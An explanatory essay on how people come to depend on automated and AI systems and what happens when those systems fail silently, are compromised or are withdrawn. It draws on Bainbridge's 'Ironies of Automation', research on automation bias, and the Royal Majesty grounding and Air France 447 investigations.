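# Depending on a single AI system for critical judgement, and what happens when it goes silent or is compromised

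## How people come to depend on one system, and the ways it can fail them

Automation, the use of machines for work that people would otherwise do, now extends well into decision-making. Autopilots hold an aircraft's course, control computers keep chemical plants within their limits, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems suggest diagnoses, sort surveillance data and write software. In most of these settings, a person is still responsible for the result. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied for decades what happens to that person when the machine stops or goes wrong.

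A person depends on a system for a critical judgement when they could not reach an adequate decision in time without it. A doctor who needs twenty minutes to read a scan unaided depends on diagnostic software if the patient has only five minutes, but not if the patient can wait an hour. Some people come to depend on a system because they never learned the task or have lost the skill. Others still have the skill, but the data reach them only through the system, or the caseload has grown too large for any human staff to handle. Dependence caused by caseload is easy to overlook because every member of staff can still do any single case by hand.

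Depending on one system can be reasonable. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching from an aircraft carrier. The US Navy instructs them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult stroke, because the flight computer sets the angle that clears the deck and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft. Whether this arrangement is wise depends on how often the computer fails, whether the pilot finds out in time, and what the pilot can then do.

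### Four ways to lose a system

Failures differ most, for the person at the desk, in what that person knows about them.

| Failure | What has happened | What the operator knows |
|---|---|---|
| Announced loss | The system stops | That it has stopped, though perhaps not why or for how long |
| Silent degradation | The system keeps running in a worse state | Nothing new |
| Compromise | Someone has tampered with the system or its inputs, so that it gives wrong answers while appearing normal | Nothing new |
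| Withdrawal | A vendor, customer or government ends access to a system that still works | That access has ended or soon will |

When an AI system visibly fails, its operator knows to take over, even if they then do the work badly. They get no such signal if the system keeps running but becomes less accurate. For example, a hospital might move its diagnostic software to a new scanner whose images differ slightly from the old ones. The software would keep producing diagnoses, but more of them would be wrong, and nobody would have a reason to check.

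A compromised system looks the same to the operator as a degraded one, but compromise is worse because an attacker can choose which answers are wrong. A competent attacker would leave the routine answers correct, to keep the operator's trust, and corrupt the few that matter.

Unlike most failures, withdrawal leaves the operator with nothing to repair. Any remedy depends on a contract or a political decision, and the operator may get weeks of notice or none.

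Silent degradation can also become an announced loss once somebody notices it and switches the system off. Much of the damage therefore depends on how long it takes someone to notice.

### What reliance does to attention

In a survey of how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" only for over-reliance, which they said can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Later work mostly discusses these problems as complacency and automation bias.

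Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the system doesn't flag. For example, a pharmacist may read "allergic to penicillin" in a patient's notes but still dispense a penicillin because the prescribing software proposes it and shows no warning.

Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a current form of it among users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and stop along the way to ask for permission. Users approve so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention to them. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated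 one for attention. It would be unfair to call this laziness, because paying less attention to a system that never seems to fail is a reasonable way to get through a busy shift, until the system fails.

Automation bias and complacency overlap, but *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, separates them by the type of error that exposes each one. Automation bias shows up when the system gives incorrect advice, and complacency shows up when it fails to give advice it should have given. The distinction is useful for the four failures because a degraded or compromised system can recommend the wrong thing or fail to flag something it used to catch.

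Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It is different from general knowledge of how a plant works. An operator may know from general knowledge that a relief valve matters a great deal at a particular point in a procedure, but still lack situation awareness because they don't know whether the valve is open or closed.

People who lose that awareness while monitoring a task respond slowly or poorly when they suddenly have to do it themselves. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. A driver who has to take over halfway into a skid, after the car has steered itself for an hour, must work out the speed, the road surface and the direction of the slide before any driving skill can help.

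### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made the argument that connects these ideas. She was writing chiefly about the process industries, where a control computer ran the plant and an operator stood by for abnormal conditions.

She argued that a designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them only the tasks that can't be automated. Those tasks are an arbitrary collection, but they usually amount to watching the automatic system and taking over if it fails.

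Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level in a few actions, while a novice makes the output swing above and below the target. After long enough as a monitor, the experienced operator performs like the novice, and may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction a moment earlier.

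Taking over from an automated system requires knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by operating it and seeing what happens, so they mostly don't retain theory taught in a classroom without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that report a similar loss of skill among people who use AI for long periods.

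Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who must take over at once has no time to do so and acts on minimal information.

Monitoring a system is also hard. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody must notice when an alarm has failed. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much, since people can copy down a figure without taking it in.

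Bainbridge described an impossible task in which a company installs a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning at its own speed, and can judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis the operator can judge the outcome. Checking is even harder with AI systems that produce long texts or code because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, there is often no single correct answer to compare the output against.

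Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so the instruments show no trend until it is too late to save the process. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She thought a graceful decline in performance, which engineers sometimes consider a virtue, was a poor quality in a machine that someone has to monitor. In the table's terms, she preferred an announced loss to silent degradation.

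Monitoring an automated system leaves operators with less skill and more to do just when they need the reverse, because they take over when something is already wrong with the process. The final irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument that draws on other people's studies, and a few of those studies count against it. In a complex cockpit simulation, overall control was better with an autopilot than without one. In another study, pilots planned in more depth during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying. Bainbridge also accepted that the difficulty largely disappears where shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, and neither can an operation that must decide within minutes whether or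 not its software is running.

### What the experiments found

If Bainbridge was right, people should perform better when a system does more of the work, but worse when that system fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested it in a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

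The team counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at any of four stages, or if it reached a later stage. In a hospital, software might flag an abnormal symptom at the first stage, combine symptoms into a diagnosis at the second, and recommend a treatment at the third. At the fourth, an infusion pump might deliver the drug.

Few of the original experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. It runs from −1, where results always get worse as automation increases, to +1, where they always get better.

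- For routine performance, with the automation working, the average across 16 experiments was +0.51.
- For performance by hand after the automation broke down, the average across nine experiments was −0.34.
- For situation awareness, the average across 11 experiments was −0.29, which only narrowly passed the usual test of significance.

The harm seemed to be concentrated at the point on the scale where a system moves from analysing information to choosing the action. Among the six experiments that crossed this point, the correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but very little data supports that figure. Judging by the results the team listed for each experiment, only two of the six had measured performance after a breakdown.

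The meta-analysis as a whole has two other limits. A rank correlation gives the order of the conditions but not the size of the differences between them, so readers cannot tell from it how much worse people became. The participants were also students in all but four of the experiments.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, addressed this second weakness. They tested licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, varying how much of a procedure a computerised assistant handled. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected drop in performance during failures did not appear.

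Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant failed to close while the assistant went on working. They also objected that eight crews per condition might be too few to detect a difference, that the study had no measure of routine performance for comparison, and that its test of situation awareness partly measured general knowledge of the plant. The crews' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the predicted pattern. Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis lacked real operators and called the effect's application to real workplaces an open question.

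In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning went through the objections one at a time and kept their sceptical conclusion. In a reply to another critic, they took the view that simple and complex technical systems differ in kind. If so, more experiments with students would not settle what happens in a control room.

The objection about the valve seems right on the narrow point. A crew that keeps its assistant while the plant malfunctions has not lost the system it depends on, and may well do better with it. The trade-off has decent support from studies of students at consoles, but it has still had few proper tests among professionals who lose a system during real work, and its size there is unknown.

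### When an unreliable system is still worth having

Suppose a practised person makes the right decision 80% of the time when working alone and 90% of the time with an AI system. After years of relying on the system, the same person working alone is right only 70% of the time. If adequate judgement means being right at least 75% of the time, this person could manage without the system at first but now depends on it.

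Outages will happen. Weight each decision by what a wrong answer would cost, and let *s* be the share of the total weight that falls during outages. Average accuracy with the AI, outages included, is then

0.90 × (1 − *s*) + 0.70 × *s* = 0.90 − 0.20*s*.

The alternative is never to adopt the system and to stay at 0.80. The two are equal when

*s* = (0.90 − 0.80) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.5.

So the AI is worth having until outages cover half of what is at stake. Because *s* is a share of stakes, not hours, a system can reach that point even if it is rarely down. Suppose it is down for ten of the 1,000 working hours in a year. If every hour matters equally, outages cover 1% of the stakes, average accuracy is 0.898, and the AI is clearly worth having. But if each of those ten hours matters 99 times as much as an ordinary one, together they matter as much as the other 990 hours combined. Outages then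 cover half the stakes, and a system that is up 99% of the time only breaks even.

The timing of an outage is often not random, and it can fall in the hours when the AI is needed most. A storm can bring in casualties and also cut the network connection, a crisis can overload a service because everyone turns to it at once, and an opponent who can cause an outage will choose the hour. A purely random outage would usually miss those hours, and over many years the average would still favour the AI. But some operations face their worst day only once, so they do not benefit from an average.

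The example also assumes that losing the system does as much harm on a hard day as on an easy one. Bainbridge's point about timing suggests otherwise. The result depends on the gap between the practised person and the person who has come to rely on the system. If both do worse in an emergency by the same amount, the threshold stays at one half. If the practised person stays at 0.80 while the reliant one drops to 0.50, the threshold falls to 0.10/0.40, or one quarter.

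Unnoticed compromise does much more harm than an announced outage. Suppose an attacker makes every answer wrong and the person catches three in ten, for an accuracy of 0.30. Each unit of stakes then loses 0.60 compared with the working system, while an announced outage loses 0.20. Compromise alone would cancel the AI's advantage of 0.10 once it affected one sixth of the stakes. If outages already affect a fifth of the stakes, they remove 0.04 of that advantage, and compromise of another tenth removes the rest. The loss from silent degradation can fall almost anywhere on this scale, depending on how bad the system has become and how much the person still checks. Withdrawal at first loses the same 0.20 per unit as an outage, but it can be permanent, or the loss can last until the person has relearned the job.

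Regular practice is one of several possible remedies. If it kept the unaided person at 0.78, outages could cover five sixths of the stakes before the AI stopped being worthwhile. Practice would help little if the AI were compromised, because a person who does not know anything is wrong has no reason to take over.

Nobody has measured all of these accuracies in a single working operation, with or without AI. The closest available view of how people watch over an automated system comes from official investigations of accidents with older automation in ships, aircraft and weapons. Investigators reconstructed these accidents in far more detail than anyone has yet managed for an AI failure, sometimes down to what the crew could see on the display and how many seconds they had. The machines were simpler and did one job each, but the people watching them had much the same task as those who now watch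 an AI system.

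## The grounding of the Royal Majesty, where a failed GPS went unnoticed

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a sandbank about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. The officers on the bridge thought they were about 17 miles further east, in the shipping lanes to Boston. Visibility was good and the sea was calm. Nobody was injured and no oil spilled, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

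The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traced the error to a loose cable on the roof of the bridge. The ship's GPS had failed the day before, about an hour after it left port. The degradation was silent because the equipment kept supplying positions, which became a little less accurate every hour.

### The voyage from Bermuda

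The ship left St. George's, Bermuda, at noon on 9 June on a 677-mile voyage that normally took about 41 hours. Most of the route crossed open ocean. The last part ran north through marked lanes that keep large ships clear of Nantucket Shoals, an area of shifting sandbanks.

An autopilot steered the ship. It took the ship's position from a Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver, compared it with the planned route and corrected the heading for wind and current. The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which calculated the ship's position using signals from radio stations on land. At about 12:30 the navigator compared the positions from the two receivers and found them within about a mile of each other.

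At 12:52 the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal because the antenna cable had begun to separate from its connector. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 and was lost permanently at 13:11. The NTSB could not establish why the connection failed. The cable lay unsecured across the roof of the bridge, where someone could trip over it, and it had been painted over at least twice.

These times come from an automatic logger at the back of the bridge, which printed the course and speed it received from the GPS. After the GPS failed, the logger printed courses of 197° and 000° in turn, while the ship was steering about 336°. Printed evidence of the fault was therefore on the bridge for almost the whole voyage.

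Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position and its heading and speed since then. If a ship steers due north at 14 knots for an hour, dead reckoning puts it 14 miles further north, even if the wind has pushed it half a mile west. A steady wind from the east-northeast pushed the Royal Majesty west-southwest at about that rate, so after 33 hours its calculated position was wrong by 17 miles.

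According to the NTSB, the crew failed to notice the GPS failure for more than 34 hours, which fits the length of the whole voyage. The ship grounded at 22:25 on 10 June, about 33 hours after the final loss of signal.

### Why nobody noticed the switch

When the receiver switched to dead reckoning, it chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch. For the rest of the voyage, its display also showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant that it had no valid satellite solution. The latitude and longitude still appeared in the same size and format as before.

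The GPS receiver's screen was about three inches by three and a half, and Degani writes in *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* that the warning letters were an eighth of an inch high. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, so an officer at the console was unlikely to hear the chirp or read the letters. It had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

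The officers still had to read this display once an hour to plot the ship's position on a paper chart. All of them testified that they had not seen SOL or DR on this voyage, although they knew what the letters meant. The NTSB suggested that familiarity might explain this, since the letters had appeared on earlier voyages each time the satellite signal dropped out, which often happened for a few minutes.

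The receiver also marked each position it sent to the autopilot as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not read that mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver that lost the satellite signal to send blank positions, stop sending or repeat the same position. Raytheon, which made the receiver, expected other equipment to check the mark. The industry standard for these messages had no code for a receiver that had switched to dead reckoning, so each company handled that case in its own way. The NTSB nevertheless held that STN Atlas should have made its software read the mark, because the company claimed compatibility with the standard, which included the mark.

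The autopilot checked the GPS by calculating its own dead-reckoning position and sounding a loud alarm if the two positions differed by more than 200 metres. At the average rate of drift, the ship was 200 metres off after about 13 minutes. But the alarm never sounded, because the GPS receiver was now also using dead reckoning, with the same heading and speed, so the two positions always matched. A second alarm, for straying from the planned track, also relied on the GPS position.

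Raytheon had designed the dead-reckoning mode as a backup in the 1980s, before the satellite network was complete. On this ship, the backup kept the autopilot's alarm from going off. STN Atlas had designed the alarm to detect a position that stopped changing. In tests after the accident, a receiver of the same model kept sending its last position when it had no heading or speed input, so a receiver without dead reckoning would have exposed the fault early in the voyage. Bainbridge's objection to machines that degrade gracefully applies here.

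The officers had reason to trust the alarm, because in earlier dropouts the GPS position had jumped about and usually set it off. They had come to rely on the alarm to reveal GPS trouble, although it was only a backup to the letters on the receiver. The NTSB called this a "primary/backup inversion", a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry.

### The other sources on board

The most direct check was to compare the GPS position with Loran-C. The officers expected the two receivers to differ by half a mile to a mile near Bermuda, and by only about 500 metres near the US coast. At the average rate of drift, the difference would have exceeded a mile after roughly two hours. The receivers were in the same room, but the second officer testified that he kept Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to verify the GPS.

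The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on 10 June and found a difference of about a mile. This is hard to accept because, according to Degani, the ship was 14 miles off its route by 17:00. Loran-C gave the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The investigators concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing the two.

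The crew normally set the depth sounder's alarm to go off when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. After the accident, investigators found it set to 0, the setting used in harbours to keep it from sounding constantly. The second officer could also have shown the depth on his console by pressing a button, but did not. The ship crossed several places with much less than 3 metres under the keel before it grounded. According to the NTSB, the usual setting might have given him as much as 40 minutes' warning.

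The captain asked his officers repeatedly about the buoys. The first, BA, marked the entrance to the lanes. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where and when he expected BA, and it matched the buoy's symbol on the radar map. But the map was positioned by GPS. The target was probably AR, a buoy that marked a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of BA, and the ship happened to be off course by about the same distance and direction. Glare from the setting sun kept the chief officer from seeing the buoy itself. He told the captain that the ship had passed BA, but didn't mention that he had identified it only by radar.

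The second officer took over at 20:00 and never found the next buoy, BB. The captain's standing orders required him to report a missing mark immediately, but when the captain telephoned to ask, the second officer said he had seen it. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have missed the buoy.

The lookouts' reports did not depend on any instrument. At about 20:30 one lookout reported a yellow light to port, and soon afterwards both reported several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the lanes and not normally visible from them. Later a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports but took no action. He was using one radar, set to a range of 6 miles, and had left the other off, as was usual in good weather. The NTSB concluded that a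 12-mile setting would have shown him Nantucket.

Two fishing crews also saw that the ship was in the wrong place and tried to call it by radio, eventually giving a position. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond. The calls did not sound urgent, and the position was about 17 miles from where he believed he was, so a correct warning seemed meant for another ship.

At about 22:20 the ship swerved unexpectedly. The captain ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at the 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. The captain had the GPS checked against Loran-C only after the grounding, and he found that it was wrong by at least 15 miles.

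### A second source helps only if someone compares it

The Royal Majesty had a working second receiver throughout the voyage. An officer who keeps a second receiver in reserve can switch to it when he knows the first has failed, but nothing prompts him to switch if the first degrades silently.

Suppose that GPS gives wrong positions without warning on one voyage in 1,000 and Loran-C on one in 100, and that the two faults are unrelated. An officer who uses Loran-C only after the GPS has visibly failed will still follow a wrong position on one voyage in 1,000. Both systems will go wrong on the same voyage only once in 100,000 voyages, and an officer who compares them every hour will be misled only if their errors also agree. Loran-C is therefore worth checking even though it is less reliable than GPS.

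However, the receivers in this example disagree on about 11 voyages in 1,000, and Loran-C is wrong on ten of those, so an officer could easily learn to dismiss every disagreement as a Loran-C error. Comparing two sources can show him that something is wrong, but he needs a third, such as the depth of the water, to work out which one to believe.

The sources must also be independent. The captain required hourly plots on paper and compared them with the radar map when he visited the bridge. The two matched because both came from the GPS. The autopilot's check failed for a similar reason, because it used the same heading and speed inputs as the GPS receiver. Even the radar sighting of the buoy lost most of its value as a check, because the chief officer used the GPS position to identify the buoy and then took the buoy as confirmation of that position.

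### Causes and recommendations

The NTSB gave four probable causes. The watch officers relied too heavily on the automated bridge system, and Majesty Cruise Line had not trained them adequately to use it. The system and its operating procedures had design faults. The second officer failed to act on several signs that the ship was off course. The NTSB also found that weak international standards for training, and for the design, installation and testing of such systems, had contributed.

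The second officer had joined the ship on 1 May and received three weeks of on-the-job training. The company gave its officers no formal course or test on the system. STN Atlas sold classroom and simulator training separately, and no international rule required the company to buy it. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested automating the supervision as well.

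The letters DR and SOL were on the display during nine watches, shared among three officers, and neither they nor the captain noticed them. That suggests a problem with the equipment and the routine as well as with the second officer, whose false answer about the buoy is hard to excuse. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) reconstructs the grounding from the crew's perspective to show how automation had shaped their judgements. The clues reached different people, hours apart, while the map kept showing the ship on course. The NTSB concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if its automation had been properly designed around the people using it.

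Most of the evidence about what the officers saw and did is their own testimony, and they had reason to defend themselves. Because the grounding happened in international waters, the NTSB had to work through a Coast Guard inquiry and could not summon witnesses or demand records itself.

Many of the recommendations concerned equipment:

- The NTSB asked STN Atlas to build systems that take positions from several independent receivers, compare them and alert the crew to changes in accuracy or mode.
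- It asked Raytheon to make its receivers identify the mode they were in, and to fit alarms that keep sounding until somebody silences them.
- It asked the bodies responsible for the data standards to add an explicit signal for dead reckoning.
- Through the US Coast Guard, it sought international rules requiring independent inspection of bridge systems and an analysis of how each could fail.

It also told Majesty Cruise Line to provide formal training, require officers to use more than one source of position and stop leaving cables exposed. By the time the investigators reported, STN Atlas had updated its software to a newer version of the data standard and taken steps to keep receivers with a dead-reckoning mode off its systems.

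If the ship's equipment had compared GPS with Loran-C automatically, no officer would have had to think of doing it. The NTSB said only that the accident "may have been avoided" with such a comparison. That caution seems right, because the second officer had already explained away a missing buoy and might have done the same with an alarm that didn't show which receiver was wrong.

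## Air France 447, where the autopilot handed back control in seconds

On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. An alarm sounded immediately, but the pilots had much less time to react than the officers of the Royal Majesty, who had about 33 hours to notice that their GPS had failed. Less than a minute after the alarm, the aircraft was entering a stall, which happens when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the alarm, killing all 228 people aboard.

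Searchers took 23 months to recover the flight recorders from the sea bed. France's civil aviation investigation authority, the BEA, then reconstructed the flight almost second by second. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) contains enough detail to test several explanations of why three qualified pilots could not save a working aircraft, though it does not apportion blame.

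### Before the alarm

The Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud, through a belt of tropical storms. At 02:02 (all times are UTC) the captain left the cockpit for his scheduled rest. The copilot at the controls was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The other copilot was 37 and had 6,547 flying hours, with more than five times his colleague's experience on this type of aircraft. The captain had nevertheless implied that the junior copilot was in charge.

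Both copilots were paying attention to the flight. They discussed the turbulence ahead and the junior copilot wanted to climb, but the outside air was too warm to allow it. At about 02:08 they turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar, and slowed slightly.

The aircraft measured its speed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. It had three separate sources of speed data, and the flight-control computers used the middle value and rejected any source that differed too much from the others. This works well when one probe is faulty. However, ice crystals can block several probes at once, which makes icing a common-cause failure, a single event that disables both a system and its backup. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

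### From the alarm to the impact

At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm, and the automatic control of engine thrust disconnected too. An A330's flight controls normally operate in a mode called normal law, in which the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. When the measured speeds fell sharply, the computers switched to alternate law, in which the aircraft can stall and the pilots get only a warning.

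The alarm was far more noticeable than the faulty speeds. The pilots could also see the aircraft rolling to the right, by 8 degrees in two seconds, and the altimeter falsely showed a loss of about 300 feet. They needed to infer that the aircraft was flying normally and only the speed readings had failed, then keep its nose and engine power close to where they had been. The junior copilot took the controls, moved the stick from side to side almost to its limits, and pulled the nose up. Within about five seconds, the pull had set off a brief stall warning, and his colleague asked, "What is that?"

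Eleven seconds after the alarm, the senior copilot said they had lost the speeds. He was right, but neither pilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. He began reading out messages from the central warning screen, which listed the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law but not the faulty speed readings that had caused both. Meanwhile, the aircraft was climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

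A climb that steep at high altitude uses up speed. At 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8, an A330 moves through the air at about 461 knots. If the engines only balance drag, climbing 3,000 feet reduces this to about 380 knots, and raising the nose also increases drag.

The senior copilot saw the climb on his instruments and told his colleague several times to descend. The junior copilot agreed and lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. By 02:10:49 he had the roll under control, the nose was only about 6 degrees up, and the aircraft had not yet stalled. The left-hand display had been showing the correct speed again for about 13 seconds, but the aircraft was now flying 50 knots slower than before the climb.

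At 02:10:51, 46 seconds after the alarm, the stall warning returned and sounded continuously. A synthetic voice repeated "stall", along with a noise like a cricket. A few seconds later the airframe began to shake, another sign of an approaching stall. The pilots had to believe the warning and push the nose down quickly, because within nine seconds the aircraft was too high for its engines to maintain its speed, and only a descent could have brought it back within its limits. The junior copilot applied full power and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

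About a minute after the alarm, the original fault had cleared and all three speed displays agreed on 185 knots, but the crew now had a much worse problem.

The captain returned at 02:11:42. He could see that the nose was pointing up, the engines were near full power and the altitude was about 35,000 feet, roughly what it had been when he left, but the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute. The copilots told him they had lost control and had "tried everything". He had not seen the stall begin, and the stall warning stopped within seconds of his arrival. He had about 20 seconds to recognise the stall before about 02:12, when the air was meeting the wings at an angle of around 40 degrees. The BEA judged that from there, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. The aircraft hit the water at 02:14:28, with its nose still up.

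### Why the stall warning stopped

The stall warning depended on sensors that measured the angle of attack, which is the angle at which air meets the aircraft. These sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading. To prevent false alarms, the designers made the computers reject the angle readings whenever all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots, and without a valid angle the warning could not sound.

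During the stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped even though the stall had worsened. When the junior copilot lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds rose above 60 knots and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. A pilot relying on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose, the correct action, was a mistake.

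This may have confused the captain, who heard the warning only intermittently. But it cannot explain how the stall began, because the warning had first sounded continuously for 54 seconds. No cockpit display showed the angle of attack, so the pilots could not check the warning against it.

### Handling, awareness or design

The BEA called the junior copilot's first stick movements abrupt and excessive, which supports the view that he lacked handling skill. He had flown 61 hours in the previous 30 days, with one landing and two take-offs, and an internal Air France review found that its long-haul pilots sometimes handled aircraft poorly. But there is little evidence that he had lost a skill he once had. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the angle of attack in cruise is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning. In alternate law,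 the aircraft also responded to sideways stick movements in a way the junior copilot was not used to.

Poor handling also does not explain why he kept pulling the nose up after he had the roll under control. The BEA could not establish the reason. He may have been acting on his earlier wish to climb, concentrating on the roll, or overloaded by the number of things he had to follow.

He may also have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. At about 02:11:42 he said he had the impression of speed, then reduced the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Pilots learn to fear overspeed, and the copilots had been taught in theory that shaking of the airframe could mean either overspeed or a stall, though on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The warning screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum. If he also thought the aircraft was still protected against stalling, a stall warning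 would have made no sense to him.

A loss of situation awareness therefore explains much of what happened after the first few seconds. The copilots lost track of the flight mostly after they took over, when they had to fly the aircraft and diagnose a fault at the same time. Just before the alarm, they had been planning the route and adjusting the speed, so the usual form of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person stops following a task while a machine does it, fits less well.

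The cockpit's design made that harder. The computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but they displayed no message about it. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. Each pilot had a small sidestick, and neither could easily see how the other was moving theirs. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows a pilot where to point the nose, vanished and reappeared several times. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning, it reappeared, directing a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, which the junior copilot seems to have followed.

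The best evidence about the design comes from earlier cases, studied by the BEA, in which A330s and similar aircraft lost their speed readings in cruise. None of those crews applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and almost all who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. That many pilots are unlikely to have been individually careless, so poor displays and training better explain the failure to diagnose the fault. But in the known events before the accident, no aircraft had strayed far from its flight path. The displays alone do not explain Flight 447's sharp climb, which began before the pilots had read most of the messages.

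The BEA found that confusion and the breakdown of teamwork made each other worse, and it did not choose a single explanation. Its most general criticism was that Airbus, Air France and the regulators had all assumed that having a procedure was adequate protection against blocked probes. The procedure would work only if a crew first steadied the aircraft and then identified the fault. On flight 447 the same shock and overload disrupted both steps, so the human fallback had a common-cause failure too.

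### Which skills airline pilots keep

Bainbridge expected manual control skills to fade with disuse. An experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center suggests that, for experienced pilots, the thinking skills needed for manual flying fade more than the control skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a full flight simulator. The seven captains and nine first officers averaged 17,844 flying hours. Each had to do all the flying, alongside a second pilot who worked for the experimenters and carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

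The pilots flew parts of a flight with full automation, with the autopilot off but the flight director on, and with both off. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both off, yet their hand-flying was mostly sound. While approaching the airport area, they missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots under full automation and 7 of 48 with both off, a difference too small to be statistically significant in this sample. They were less precise when they abandoned a landing and climbed away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions.

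They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and selects the next step of the route. They could still tune and follow the old radio beacons, but they struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next, which Casner described in Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work". Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

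Casner and colleagues also switched off the warnings for failed instruments, without telling the pilots, and introduced three faults. In the test closest to flight 447, they made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. All 16 pilots remarked on the problem and 15 eventually diagnosed it. But 15 also followed the false readings until they triggered the stall warning, which on this aircraft shakes the control column. Half the pilots set it off no more than twice, and the other half 4 to 13 times.

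Fourteen of the 16 simulator pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, unlike the junior copilot on flight 447, although his difficulty in making sense of the readings was common. The comparison is loose because the simulator pilots knew they were in an experiment, had far more experience than he did, and felt the warning through their hands.

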